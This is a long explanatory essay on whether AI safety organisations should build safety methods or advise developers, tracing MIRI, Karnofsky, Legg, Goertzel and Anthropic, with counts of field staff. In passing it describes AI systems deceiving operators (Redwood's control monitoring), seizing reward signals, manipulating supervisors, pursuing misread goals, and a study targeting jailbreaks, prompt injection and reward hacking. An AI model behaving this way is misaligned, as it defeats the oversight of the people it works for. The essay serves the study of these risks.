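# Should AI safety organisations build technical solutions or advise those who do?

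## What building and advising mean, and which organisations do which

AI safety organisations try to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. They include research charities, university centres, government institutes and, by their own account, some of the companies that make the most capable models. Since about 2000 the people who run and fund them have disagreed over whether such an organisation should build technical solutions itself or advise those who do.

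Building means doing the technical work oneself, either inventing and testing safety methods or training the AI system. These two jobs have little in common, and a person can favour one and oppose the other. Advising means giving judgements or recommendations to those who build, without the power to decide what happens to the system. An adviser may be a philosopher on a company's ethics panel or an engineer who has spent three weeks trying to make a model misbehave.

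### Alignment

The technical problem behind the dispute is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. The problem exists because developers train a modern model rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a large neural network, first so that it predicts text and then so that its answers or actions score well on some measure of quality. If that measure is the approval of human raters, a model can score well by being right, but also by flattering the raters or hiding its mistakes, and developers cannot tell from the scores alone which habit they have taught. They also cannot be sure how the model will act in situations unlike those in its training.

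Some people expect this gap to become dangerous as systems grow more capable. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the usual argument: people will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals, such systems may seek power to achieve them, and developers may release them without enough safeguards. Someone who doubts any of these steps can still want alignment solved, because a model that misleads its users is already a bad product.

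### Five kinds of work

Theoretical safety researchers use mathematics to study what would make an AI system safe, often one that nobody has built yet. One organisation doing this work is the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that the computer scientist Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Its researchers look for a formal way to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so that they could estimate the chance of a rare, disastrous output without waiting for it to happen. The centre publishes papers and relies on grants and donations. It has no say over whether a company releases a model, and its results would reach a commercial system only if a developer used them.

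Work on safety methods for existing models is closer to engineering. Much of it produces safeguards. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of research programmes, describes these as layers of defence around a running model, such as classifiers and monitors that detect and block harmful behaviour. Their makers accept that the model itself may stay flawed. Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit, goes further and assumes that the model may be trying to deceive its operators. It develops procedures for getting useful work from such a model anyway, an approach it calls AI control. In one procedure, a weaker but more trustworthy model reads the code that a stronger model has written and passes the most suspicious parts to a human. Redwood depends mainly on philanthropic grants. It can publish a procedure and show developers how to use it, but it cannot make them use it.

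Only a handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The best known of these frontier developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started in 2021, has built its brand around safety more than the others have. It makes the Claude models with money from investors and customers, and decides, within the law, when to put a model on sale. Its staff do both safety research and capability work, which is work that makes AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on safety.

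Evaluators test a model and report what they find. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists several families of test, including whether a model can complete long, complex tasks on its own and whether it has dangerous knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, specialises in tests of autonomy and pays for them largely with donations. It is an outside evaluator, meaning that it does not belong to the developer whose models it tests, and it sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. An unfavourable report from METR may embarrass a company or change its mind, but METR cannot stop the company from releasing a model. METR's staff write code and run experiments, so their work is as technical as Redwood's, but they count as advisers because the developer decides whether to act on their findings.

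Companies and governments both receive advice on ethics and policy. Companies have taken it from ethics boards, panels usually made up of outsiders who advise on the ethics of products, and from ethics teams, employees whose job is to bring ethical concerns into product development. Governments can turn to research centres such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. For one recent report, CSET used a classifier to find about 1.6 million openings for people who develop AI in American job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026. CSET began in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that also pays for much technical safety research. CSET can affect a release only through the laws and rules that its readers make.

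Anthropic is therefore the only one of these five organisations that can put a safety method into a frontier model, or keep a model off the market, on its own authority. The theorists at the Alignment Research Center and the engineers at Redwood build safety methods but, like the policy analysts, depend on others to adopt their work. Michael Dickens makes a related point in a review of the field commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities, writing that technical and policy research both reduce risk only when companies and governments adopt the results.

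Legislators could give outsiders more power over AI developers. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving early access to them. The same month, two members of the US House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe were adequate and, if they were not, say what the company should change. The draft did not force companies to comply, but a Trahan aide told Transformer that the bill as introduced would, in which case the auditors would no longer be advisers.

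### From one institute to a field

When the argument began, there was hardly anyone to advise. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two backers. The institute intended to build an advanced AI itself. From about 2001 Yudkowsky called the goal Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI designed so that its goals stay good for people. The institute reasoned that a Friendly AI would exist only if someone built one, and no large developer was working on the problem. Yudkowsky had other reasons for thinking that safety specialists must do the technical work, but in those years it was enough that nobody else was doing it.

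DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, and both came to employ safety researchers, as Anthropic has since its founding. Outside evaluators are newer. METR in its present form, Apollo Research in Britain, the state-run UK AI Security Institute and the US government institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation all date from 2023. A safety specialist in 2026 can therefore work for a developer, for an independent organisation that tests developers' models, or for a government that does the same.

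The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, has switched, or nearly switched, from building to advising. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) marks its technical research as closed in 2024 and lists it among the advocacy groups from that year.

### How many people do this work

McAleese's analysis is also the best recent count of the field. He found AI safety organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many full-time equivalents each employed. For 2025 he estimated about 600 people in technical safety work and 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. He fitted an exponential curve to the technical staff numbers that rises 21 per cent a year, with most of the growth after 2020. By his estimates, non-technical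 staff grew even faster, although some of that increase may come from a more thorough search.

The two totals do not separate builders from advisers. McAleese counts evaluators as technical, and METR, Apollo and the UK institute together account for 100 people, about one in six of the technical total. One of the largest non-technical entries, with 50 people, is the European AI Office, a regulator with legal powers over developers. Most of the remaining non-technical staff are not campaigners either. Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates by three to one. His impression is that technical research gets considerably more money than policy work, though he made no serious attempt to measure it.

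The figures for individual organisations are rough, and readers of McAleese's post corrected them in both directions. He listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a member put the number nearer 18. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff work on topics that belong in the count. One version of the technical table includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. A larger gap arises because McAleese counted only people at organisations he could identify as doing safety work. He therefore left out university researchers who work on the same problems under another name, and he probably missed many groups in China.

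Developers' own safety staff are the hardest to count, because the companies do not publish the numbers. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion sought an outside estimate for her March 2026 column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* She asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The firm found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 per cent. It found 119 at Anthropic, while McAleese puts the number in technical work there at 40.

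Much of the difference must come from definitions. Glass.ai's count included people who secure systems against attack or protect users' mental health, safety fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who earn bounties for reporting bugs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none would supply a better one. Anthropic added that safety work runs through all its key teams. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check it. Replacing McAleese's figure for technical staff at these companies with the 373 would raise his technical total from about 600 to about 900. The new total would mix two definitions, so it is useful only for showing how much the answer depends on who is counted.

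Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a looser figure when a reader asked how many people work on the risk from misaligned AI. From knowing the organisations, he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands". He mentioned newer estimates that 80,000 Hours had commissioned, but they are unpublished. Going by the available figures, somewhat over a thousand people probably worked at recognised safety organisations and teams in 2025, or a few thousand under a generous definition. With so few people, the choice between building and advising matters, because anyone who does one is unavailable for the other.

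### Where the views part

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found no consensus on what mistakes the field had made. Some said it had supported the leading AI companies and so helped to start a race. Others said it had long ignored policy as a route to safety. The sample is small and includes nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several interviewees criticised, but people still make both complaints, and the two suggest different remedies. They raise four questions that evidence can help answer.

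One question is whether people who did not design a system can make it safe, or even judge whether it is safe. If the hard part of alignment is in choices developers make early in design and training, an outsider running tests may find symptoms but miss their cause. Being an outsider is much less of a disadvantage if good tests and safeguards work on a model no matter who built it.

Advisers also need developers to listen. Researchers can study whether they follow advice that would cost them money or delay a product by examining the record of ethics boards and ethics teams, without settling any questions about alignment.

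An organisation that trains its own frontier models can use its safety methods without having to persuade anyone else to adopt them. But it needs revenue and has rivals who may release first, so it may gradually give up safety work to keep pace.

To judge a model well, evaluators may need to see what the developer's employees see, but the developer grants that access and can withdraw it. Developers and evaluators have only begun to test whether an evaluator can work inside a company on those terms and still publish findings that the company dislikes.

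## The view that safety specialists must do the technical work themselves

Yudkowsky's main argument for doing the technical work was that the hardest problems in making advanced AI safe are technical, that people who cannot work on them cannot give useful advice about them, and that developers cannot add the solutions to a system they have already designed. This argument would hold even if many others were already working on AI safety. He wanted the Singularity Institute to invent the safety methods and then use them to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks.

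### Why ethicists would miss the hard part

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Should ethicists be inside or outside a profession?*, argued against leaving ethics to outsiders. He wrote the essay in 2007, after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told a New Scientist interviewer that it made no sense to ask scientists to worry about the bad effects of their discoveries. Minsky said they were no better at this than anyone else and that preventing harm was a job for politicians. Yudkowsky thought this division of labour would fail for the same reason that painting would fail if one profession moved the brush and another, which knew nothing about paint, was responsible for beauty.

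Yudkowsky's main example is an escalator. An engineer who wants to keep people safe will design it so that it cannot suddenly speed up and throw its riders into the ceiling. A safety inspector can check the engineer's work afterwards but does not create the design. Yudkowsky recognised that managers might still want to sell the escalator sooner and without the expensive safety devices. He contrasted the first ironclad steamships, whose engineers he believed had been free to add whatever safety features they liked, with the Titanic, a product of fierce price competition. He cited no evidence for this history. In his view, a safe product needs both conscientious engineers and someone to protect their work from pressure by managers.

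Yudkowsky thought outsiders would do especially badly in AI because everyday concepts stop working there. People rarely have to ask who counts as a person. When they do, as in the American court battle over whether to keep Terri Schiavo alive in a vegetative state, the dispute can throw a country into turmoil. An AI system may have only some of the properties that always come together in human beings, so its designers have to decide which ones matter. That takes a technical vocabulary. Yudkowsky distinguished, for example, wanting something for itself (terminal value) from wanting it as a means to something else (instrumental value). He also distinguished a utility function, which scores outcomes by how good they are, from a probability distribution, which scores them by how likely they are. A politician who confused these terms, he wrote, would not understand some of the problems of Friendly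 AI, let alone the solutions.

He also distrusted the incentives of professional ethicists. He argued that to earn a living, they have to make ethics seem difficult enough to need a specialist, but not so technical that it scares off the foundation directors who approve their grants. He wanted AI researchers who had learned some philosophy. He thought technical knowledge was necessary but not sufficient, and suspected that most AI researchers were not good at ethics.

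Some readers found the standard too strict. Peter McCluskey objected that it seemed to tell him to ignore Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of AI, and listen only to people like Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Another reader pointed out that most bioethicists, whom Yudkowsky had accused of writing for one another, help hospitals decide what to do about particular patients. McCluskey's example is a problem for Yudkowsky because the essay is inconsistent about what it requires. In some places an ethicist needs a technical grasp of AI, which a philosopher can acquire from outside the profession. In others the ethicist must have practised within it, a requirement that Yudkowsky, a theorist, might have struggled to meet himself.

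*Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, a later online post, gives the argument in its shortest form. It reproduces Yudkowsky's reply to a Cornell computer scientist who believed that the field was starting to take the risks seriously, and who had mentioned a course on the ethical and social challenges of AI and a well-attended talk by a labour economist. Yudkowsky expected ethical discussion to do more harm than good by drawing attention away from the technical questions that decide whether things turn out well. He compared AI to a bridge. In his words, "How not to have the bridge fall down is hard", but everyone already agrees that it should not fall down and kill people, so an ethicist has little to add.

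The post illustrates the hard part with an example in which developers want an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without doing anything strange or disruptive along the way. Nobody disputes what the developers want. But the task demands extremely high intelligence, and a system that intelligent could find many ways to do it that the developers would hate. The technical problem is getting the system to do this one thing and nothing else. If the developers first had to settle what morality is, or how to combine everybody's values, they would have made a disastrous design mistake and should start again.

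This follows from what Yudkowsky calls the minimality principle. Every increase in the power of the first AGI adds danger, so its developers should use it for the least dangerous plan that would stop later AGIs from destroying the world. That plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AGI. For example, searching for strategies across every field of knowledge is more dangerous than searching within one, so a careful design might make wide searches rare and visible to the programmers. Moral reasoning is another kind of thinking to avoid. An ethicist advising such a project on values would be working on a question that the engineers were trying to keep out of the machine. Ethicists reply that deciding whose values a system serves is itself a hard problem.

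Yudkowsky had earlier made a more ambitious proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on that. By 2013 he had set it aside as too difficult for the time being, but he still thought that most of the difficulty lay in engineering. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a discussion from the year before, he guessed that choosing the rule from which an AI would derive its values was 10 per cent of the work. The other 90 per cent was designing the rest of the system so that it would keep following the rule while it improved itself. This explains his priorities, since by his estimate an adviser who dealt perfectly with the values would have solved only a tenth of the problem.

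### What a Friendly AI specialist does

Yudkowsky described the job most fully in 2012, in answer to Holden Karnofsky, who doubted that the world needed it. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute had overlooked a simpler route to safety, which was to build tools instead of agents.

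A route planner such as Google Maps scores many possible routes and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. Karnofsky wrote that programs of this kind first calculate which action would best achieve some goal, and then either display the result or carry it out. Programmers can choose to have them display it. An AGI that only displayed its results would be a tool, with no wishes of its own and so no reason to trick its user. It might even be so helpful in working out how to make a safe agent that all earlier theory about Friendly AI would become irrelevant.

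Yudkowsky replied that the English instruction "only show the user a plan" sounds much less safe once somebody tries to write it as a program. The program could display any number of things, so it needs a rule for scoring them. One candidate, which sounds like a definition of honesty, is to score each answer by how well the user's beliefs after reading it match what then happens. Yudkowsky tested this rule on a case that a reader had suggested.

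A sick man asks an AI system for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system replies that he will soon die whatever he does, and that this forecast is 99.999 per cent reliable. In despair he kills himself. The answer earns a high score for accuracy because the forecast came true, and it also meets his request because the disease is gone at no cost. If the programmers instead scored answers by how good the result is for the man, the system might tell him something false whenever a false belief would lead him to a high-scoring result. If they measured the result by his happiness, the highest-scoring answer might be one that persuaded him to take drugs.

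Yudkowsky argued that each rule sounds harmless until someone works out which answer scores best under it, though he did not claim that any particular one of these failures was certain. Having a person read the plan before acting on it does not help much either. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but the basis for it was a tree of billions of possible continuations that no player could follow. Similarly, someone who is given a DNA sequence and promised that the resulting protein will cure cancer has to take that on faith.

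Yudkowsky describes a Friendly AI specialist as someone who can look at the mathematics of a proposed AI and see what the system would do in the real world. His standard example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the actions with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it would need unlimited computing power, but a specialist can still read the equations. The reward reaches AIXI as an input signal, and the formula doesn't distinguish earning the reward from taking control of the signal. AIXI also assumes a boundary between itself and the world, so it might drop an anvil on its own head without predicting any harm. A specialist should find such faults and then design mathematics without them.

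Yudkowsky thought that a tool AI would need the same specialists as an agent. Someone who knows how an agent's goals go wrong can also examine a tool's scoring rule, just as someone who can optimise sales for an orange company can do it for a banana company. He accepted that Karnofsky might be right that tools were safer, but thought that deciding this also required a specialist.

In principle, such a specialist could advise by reading other people's equations and reporting the faults. In Yudkowsky's experience, designers seldom accepted the criticism. Most told him that they had not intended the interpretation he considered fatal. He named Hutter as a rare exception, writing that Hutter had realised, after some discussion with people from the institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button.

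When a reader asked Hutter about this, he denied ever saying so and replied that these were mainly open questions. Yudkowsky agreed that the denial should be public. He suggested that Hutter had accepted the point and later talked himself out of it, but acknowledged that his own memory might be wrong. Yudkowsky's colleague Carl Shulman remembered overhearing a similar conversation with Jürgen Schmidhuber. The technical worry does not depend on the anecdote, since Hutter himself warns in his book that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. But without the anecdote, Yudkowsky's reply contains no example of a designer whom the institute had persuaded.

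It did not persuade Karnofsky either. In the discussion that followed, he pointed out that Google Maps does not think as people do, but its programmers had found ways to make its results understandable. He thought ordinary software development had overcome such difficulties many times. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps was far less complex than a human brain. Even the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to predict Netflix ratings, a blend of 107 algorithms, would be considerably harder to explain than Google Maps, he said.

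Karnofsky and Yudkowsky each foresaw part of what followed. The first widely used language models only produced text for people to read, which is close to the tool Karnofsky described. Developers have since let the same kind of model run programs and act on its own. Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect this when he argued that asking for human approval at every step is burdensome and that most software does not do it.

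### Why the institute would not simply hand over its results

In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he had never had much hope that specialists could publish a way to make AI safe and leave someone else to create the AI. He pictured the institute bringing a set of results to a project thirty years in the future that was about to destroy the world. The results would be useful only if the project had worked from the beginning with far more concern about safety than he saw anywhere in AI at the time of the conversation. The project did not have to be the institute's own.

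Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, compared the problem with autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different structure from the outset because they need guarantees about what the system will do. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a huge patchwork of machine learning algorithms that was not designed to provide such guarantees. Yudkowsky added that a team with a Friendly design could allow itself some freedom within it. It could use a statistical vision system of the sort Google might sell, for instance, because further observation soon reveals a mistaken belief about what is in front of a camera. Observation does not reveal a mistaken goal in the same way, and if an error changes part of an AI's goals while it is rewriting its own code, nothing would lead the rest of the system to detect the change. Yudkowsky was therefore much more pessimistic about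 a team that built a powerful system first and tried to make it Friendly afterwards.

His example of the danger was an AI meant to make people happy. The programmers test it 10,000 times and it works every time. They don't know that its goal is to produce smiles, which so far it can do only by making people happy. Once it is powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, it pursues the same goal by covering the world with them, and no longer makes anyone happy. The 10,000 tests could not have revealed the difference, though someone who understood the inside of the system might have seen it. The example counts against outside testers as much as against ethicists, since testers too have to judge a model largely by what it does. The other two participants, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, doubted that such a crude AI would work well enough to be dangerous, or that safety had to come first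 in the design.

Yudkowsky also saw a danger in publishing. In an interview given before the institute changed its name, he argued that anyone who knew how to build a Friendly AI could also build a much simpler one without the safeguards. He thought that if this knowledge spread, someone would do so and destroy the world. It therefore had to stay within a group small enough to contain no defectors, and that group had to build the AI. On this view, even a highly competent adviser might make things worse, because advising means sharing knowledge.

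Muehlhauser had favoured research on strategy, meaning how AI was likely to develop and what people should do about it, but he switched to favouring technical work at the beginning of 2013. He agreed that nobody else would make technical progress if the institute did not. He also expected technical work to teach the institute things about strategy that it could not learn by thinking alone. For example, he wanted to know how many of the designs close to a Friendly AI would be even worse than an AI that ignored human interests, and how much extra effort it would take to get past them. He thought people would find out only by trying to build the systems.

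Recruitment also mattered to him. In his experience, technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did and got the institute more attention from universities. He wanted recruits to think about both subjects, and was starting a reading group for some attendees of the institute's research workshops on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about strategy. The technical work was mathematical. For example, Paul Christiano, later of the Alignment Research Center, was extending a workshop result on how a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

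Another of Muehlhauser's reasons was that other organisations had taken over the strategy research and community-building that had occupied the institute for most of its history. He offered no figures for any of this. Part of his case depended on what others were doing in 2013, and would weaken if other people took up the technical work.

### Whether theory can come before experiment

Karnofsky's critique also attacked the plan to create an AGI. He asked readers to imagine a best case in which the institute has designed an AGI, believes it has a watertight argument that the AGI is Friendly, and has had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. Even then, he put the chance that switching on the AGI would lead to disaster at more than 90 per cent. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when the planners get no feedback along the way, and that this plan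 would stake everything on a theory that no experiment had tested. He quoted a comparison with cryptography by Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. Cryptographers have often proved a scheme secure and then found a mistake in the proof or in its definition of security, and they still make such mistakes after decades of practice.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a discussion thread on this part of the critique, collects replies from readers. One reply was that a careful attempt might well fail, but that disaster was almost certain without one. Other readers argued that an AGI nobody had tried to make Friendly might kill everyone, whereas an almost Friendly one, with a single sign reversed in its goals, might create a world worse than one with nobody in it. Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how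 anyone could know in advance that so many able people would all miss something. Neither side had data, and Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure.

That objection concerns creating an AGI from theory alone. It leaves room for safety research, which Karnofsky thought would be easier to do later. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, hoped for safety tools such as hidden tripwires that would shut an AGI down, without its knowing about them beforehand, if its behaviour strayed from the norm. Tallinn conceded that it was hard to judge the value of such tools when nobody knew how soon they would be needed. Karnofsky said this was exactly his issue.

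In 2013 he said that the right laboratory was one where researchers had an AI to experiment on, and that pure theory was a poor substitute. Yudkowsky wanted to know first what a safe AI would look like if computing power were unlimited. He distrusted anyone who hoped to rely on improvised fixes and a human supervisor, because the AI could manipulate the supervisor.

Researchers now have something like the laboratory Karnofsky wanted, and groups such as Redwood develop their methods on working language models. This supports Karnofsky's view of where usable methods would come from. The example of the smiles remains a problem, however, because an experiment on a weak system may not predict what a stronger one will do.

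Karnofsky shared Yudkowsky's doubt about careless projects. He wrote that a programmer reckless enough to release a powerful agent in a race for power would not slow down to use a theory of Friendliness, however good. He concluded that security measures against reckless people would do more good than theory, whereas Yudkowsky thought careful people would have to create the first AGI. GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft of the critique, agreed that its complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

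### Objections from people who wanted to build AGI

Two years before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Shane Legg raised a different problem in a comment on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. The post describes how Yudkowsky realised in late 2002 that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been a catastrophe, and decided not to proceed until he positively knew it was safe. Legg thought this approach was risky because anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that waited for a solution was unlikely to be first and therefore unlikely to affect the future. The institute was one small team among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods.

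Legg's alternative was to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, even if nobody could prove it safe. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would probably, but not certainly, kill everyone over one whose makers had never considered safety.

Yudkowsky replied that the problems of Friendly AI are the problems of AGI with the unstable solutions ruled out. He argued that a team could not design "doing the right thing" as a separate module, because it was the whole of the AI. He also said that having less time because of the race would not make the problem any easier. Another commenter added that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

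Both men therefore wanted the same people to handle safety and design, which left little for an outside adviser to do. They disagreed over whether to begin with a theory or with a working design. Legg's forecast about timing has held up well. Companies have trained and sold very capable general models while alignment remains unsolved, and the institute never produced its blueprint. His claim that a concrete design would reveal what theory misses is harder to judge, because frontier developers have learned a lot from their models but do not yet know how to align much stronger ones.

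Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, knew the institute from the inside. It had helped to fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and for a time he had the title of director of research. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) he attacked the belief that advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He could find no clear statement of the argument for it, so he put one together from four premises:

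- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with only roughly human values would probably drift away from them quickly.
- An AGI that reaches a certain level of intelligence is fairly likely to improve itself rapidly and beyond human control, an event known as a hard takeoff.
- Unless it began from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff would very probably lead to a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

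Goertzel found the first premise plausible but was not convinced, because great intelligence might bring some sympathy for other minds. He rejected the second because human values have changed over time and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion on how a takeoff would end, and expected experiments with early AGIs to show what the outcome would depend on.

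Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof of safety. A mathematical proof applies to the physical world only through assumptions, and scientists sometimes revise their physics. Safety is too vague to turn into a precise goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

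Instead he wanted to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot servants and scientists' helpers, and to study their ethics along with their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

Yudkowsky thought the charge that he sought refuge from uncertainty in mathematical proof was a caricature. He wrote in 2012 that proofs would not guarantee safety. In his view, a proof that an AI's goals will survive changes it makes to its own code gives the design a chance of working, but safety depends mostly on choosing the right thing to prove. This answers part of Goertzel's criticism but not the complaint about vagueness, because Goertzel thought that choosing the right thing to prove might be infeasible.

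Goertzel's own programme is safe only if the early systems do not take off, so much of the disagreement is about his third premise. AI systems have so far improved over years, which is closer to what he expected. But the premise is about what happens after AI reaches some threshold, so gradual progress before then does not refute it.

The two camps had some common ground. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) agreed, among other things, that humans are on a risky course in general. A commenter signing as Ben G, evidently Goertzel because he mentions his own project, wrote under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that if practical work led to the breakthrough, people who had thought deeply about Friendly AI would be extremely well placed to guide the next steps. In that role they would be advisers, though highly technical ones.

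### The institute's later course

The institute, by then called MIRI, continued its mathematical research for some years, on subjects such as decision theory and how to reason about unproved mathematical statements. At the end of 2020 it reported that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Neither Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares, then its executive director, had enough hope in the work to keep it as the institute's main effort.

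In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, published a strategy update that put policy first, communication second and research third. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than humans until people understood such systems far better. It would still support some technical research, but doubted that this would succeed unless governments gave researchers more time.

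MIRI still regarded the problem as technical, not one that ethicists or policy experts could solve, but it had lost confidence that anyone would solve it in time. It wanted governments to stop developers, so it did not set out to advise them. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made that case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

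## The view that a safety organisation should train frontier models

Anthropic's founders agreed with Yudkowsky that safety specialists must do the technical work, but disagreed that theory had to come first. They wanted to experiment on the most capable models of the day and decided they would have to train those models themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product.

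Anthropic first set out its full case in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). That document and later essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, give four reasons for a safety-minded organisation to become a frontier developer: some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, safety methods help only once they are in a deployed system, a leading company can influence its rivals and the law, and somebody less careful might otherwise lead the field. A person can reject one of these reasons and still accept the others.

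### Studying the most capable models

In 2023 Anthropic argued, as Karnofsky had ten years earlier, that safety researchers need real AI systems to experiment on. Large models also differ in kind from small ones, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. For example, a small model cannot carry out a long deception, so researchers with only small models cannot observe one or test a remedy.

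Some remedies also need a capable model to work. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge it more easily. A weak model does neither well enough to show whether the method works. Anthropic also wanted to see how such methods change as models grow, and to have convincing evidence if large models turned out to be very dangerous.

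Paying customers can send a model questions and read its answers. Anthropic said this was not enough for research on a model's internal workings (interpretability) or for experiments that retrain the model, and that researchers had to develop systems inside the company for such work. This is a good argument for access but a weaker one for training the model oneself, since a developer could let outsiders work on its models. Anthropic also did some of its safety research on small models, and planned to study harmful habits such as deception by training them into models too weak to be dangerous.

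Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment is. It described an optimistic scenario in which existing methods are almost sufficient, an intermediate one in which success takes a major scientific effort, and a pessimistic one in which nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. But it acknowledged that this scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Tests alone could not distinguish the two, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiles, but Anthropic hoped that interpretability would eventually let researchers do so.

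In September 2026, Amodei still thought researchers could learn a great deal from frontier models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He wanted to slow the growth of capabilities to gain a year or two for alignment research. His view of current models is a reason to have frontier models to study, but it also suggests that researchers could learn a lot before anyone trains a stronger one.

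### What automated researchers did with small models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, offer some evidence on how much safety research requires a frontier model of one's own. Two of them worked at Anthropic, one as a fellow, and the third at the University of California, Berkeley. They set AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models:

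- giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy)
- complying with a harmful request disguised to get past safeguards (a jailbreak)
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or other data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support (hallucination)
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

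Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single processor, received a score and tried again. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before)

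A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would therefore score one half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. That mean drops to zero if even one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by training for a single test and neglecting the others.

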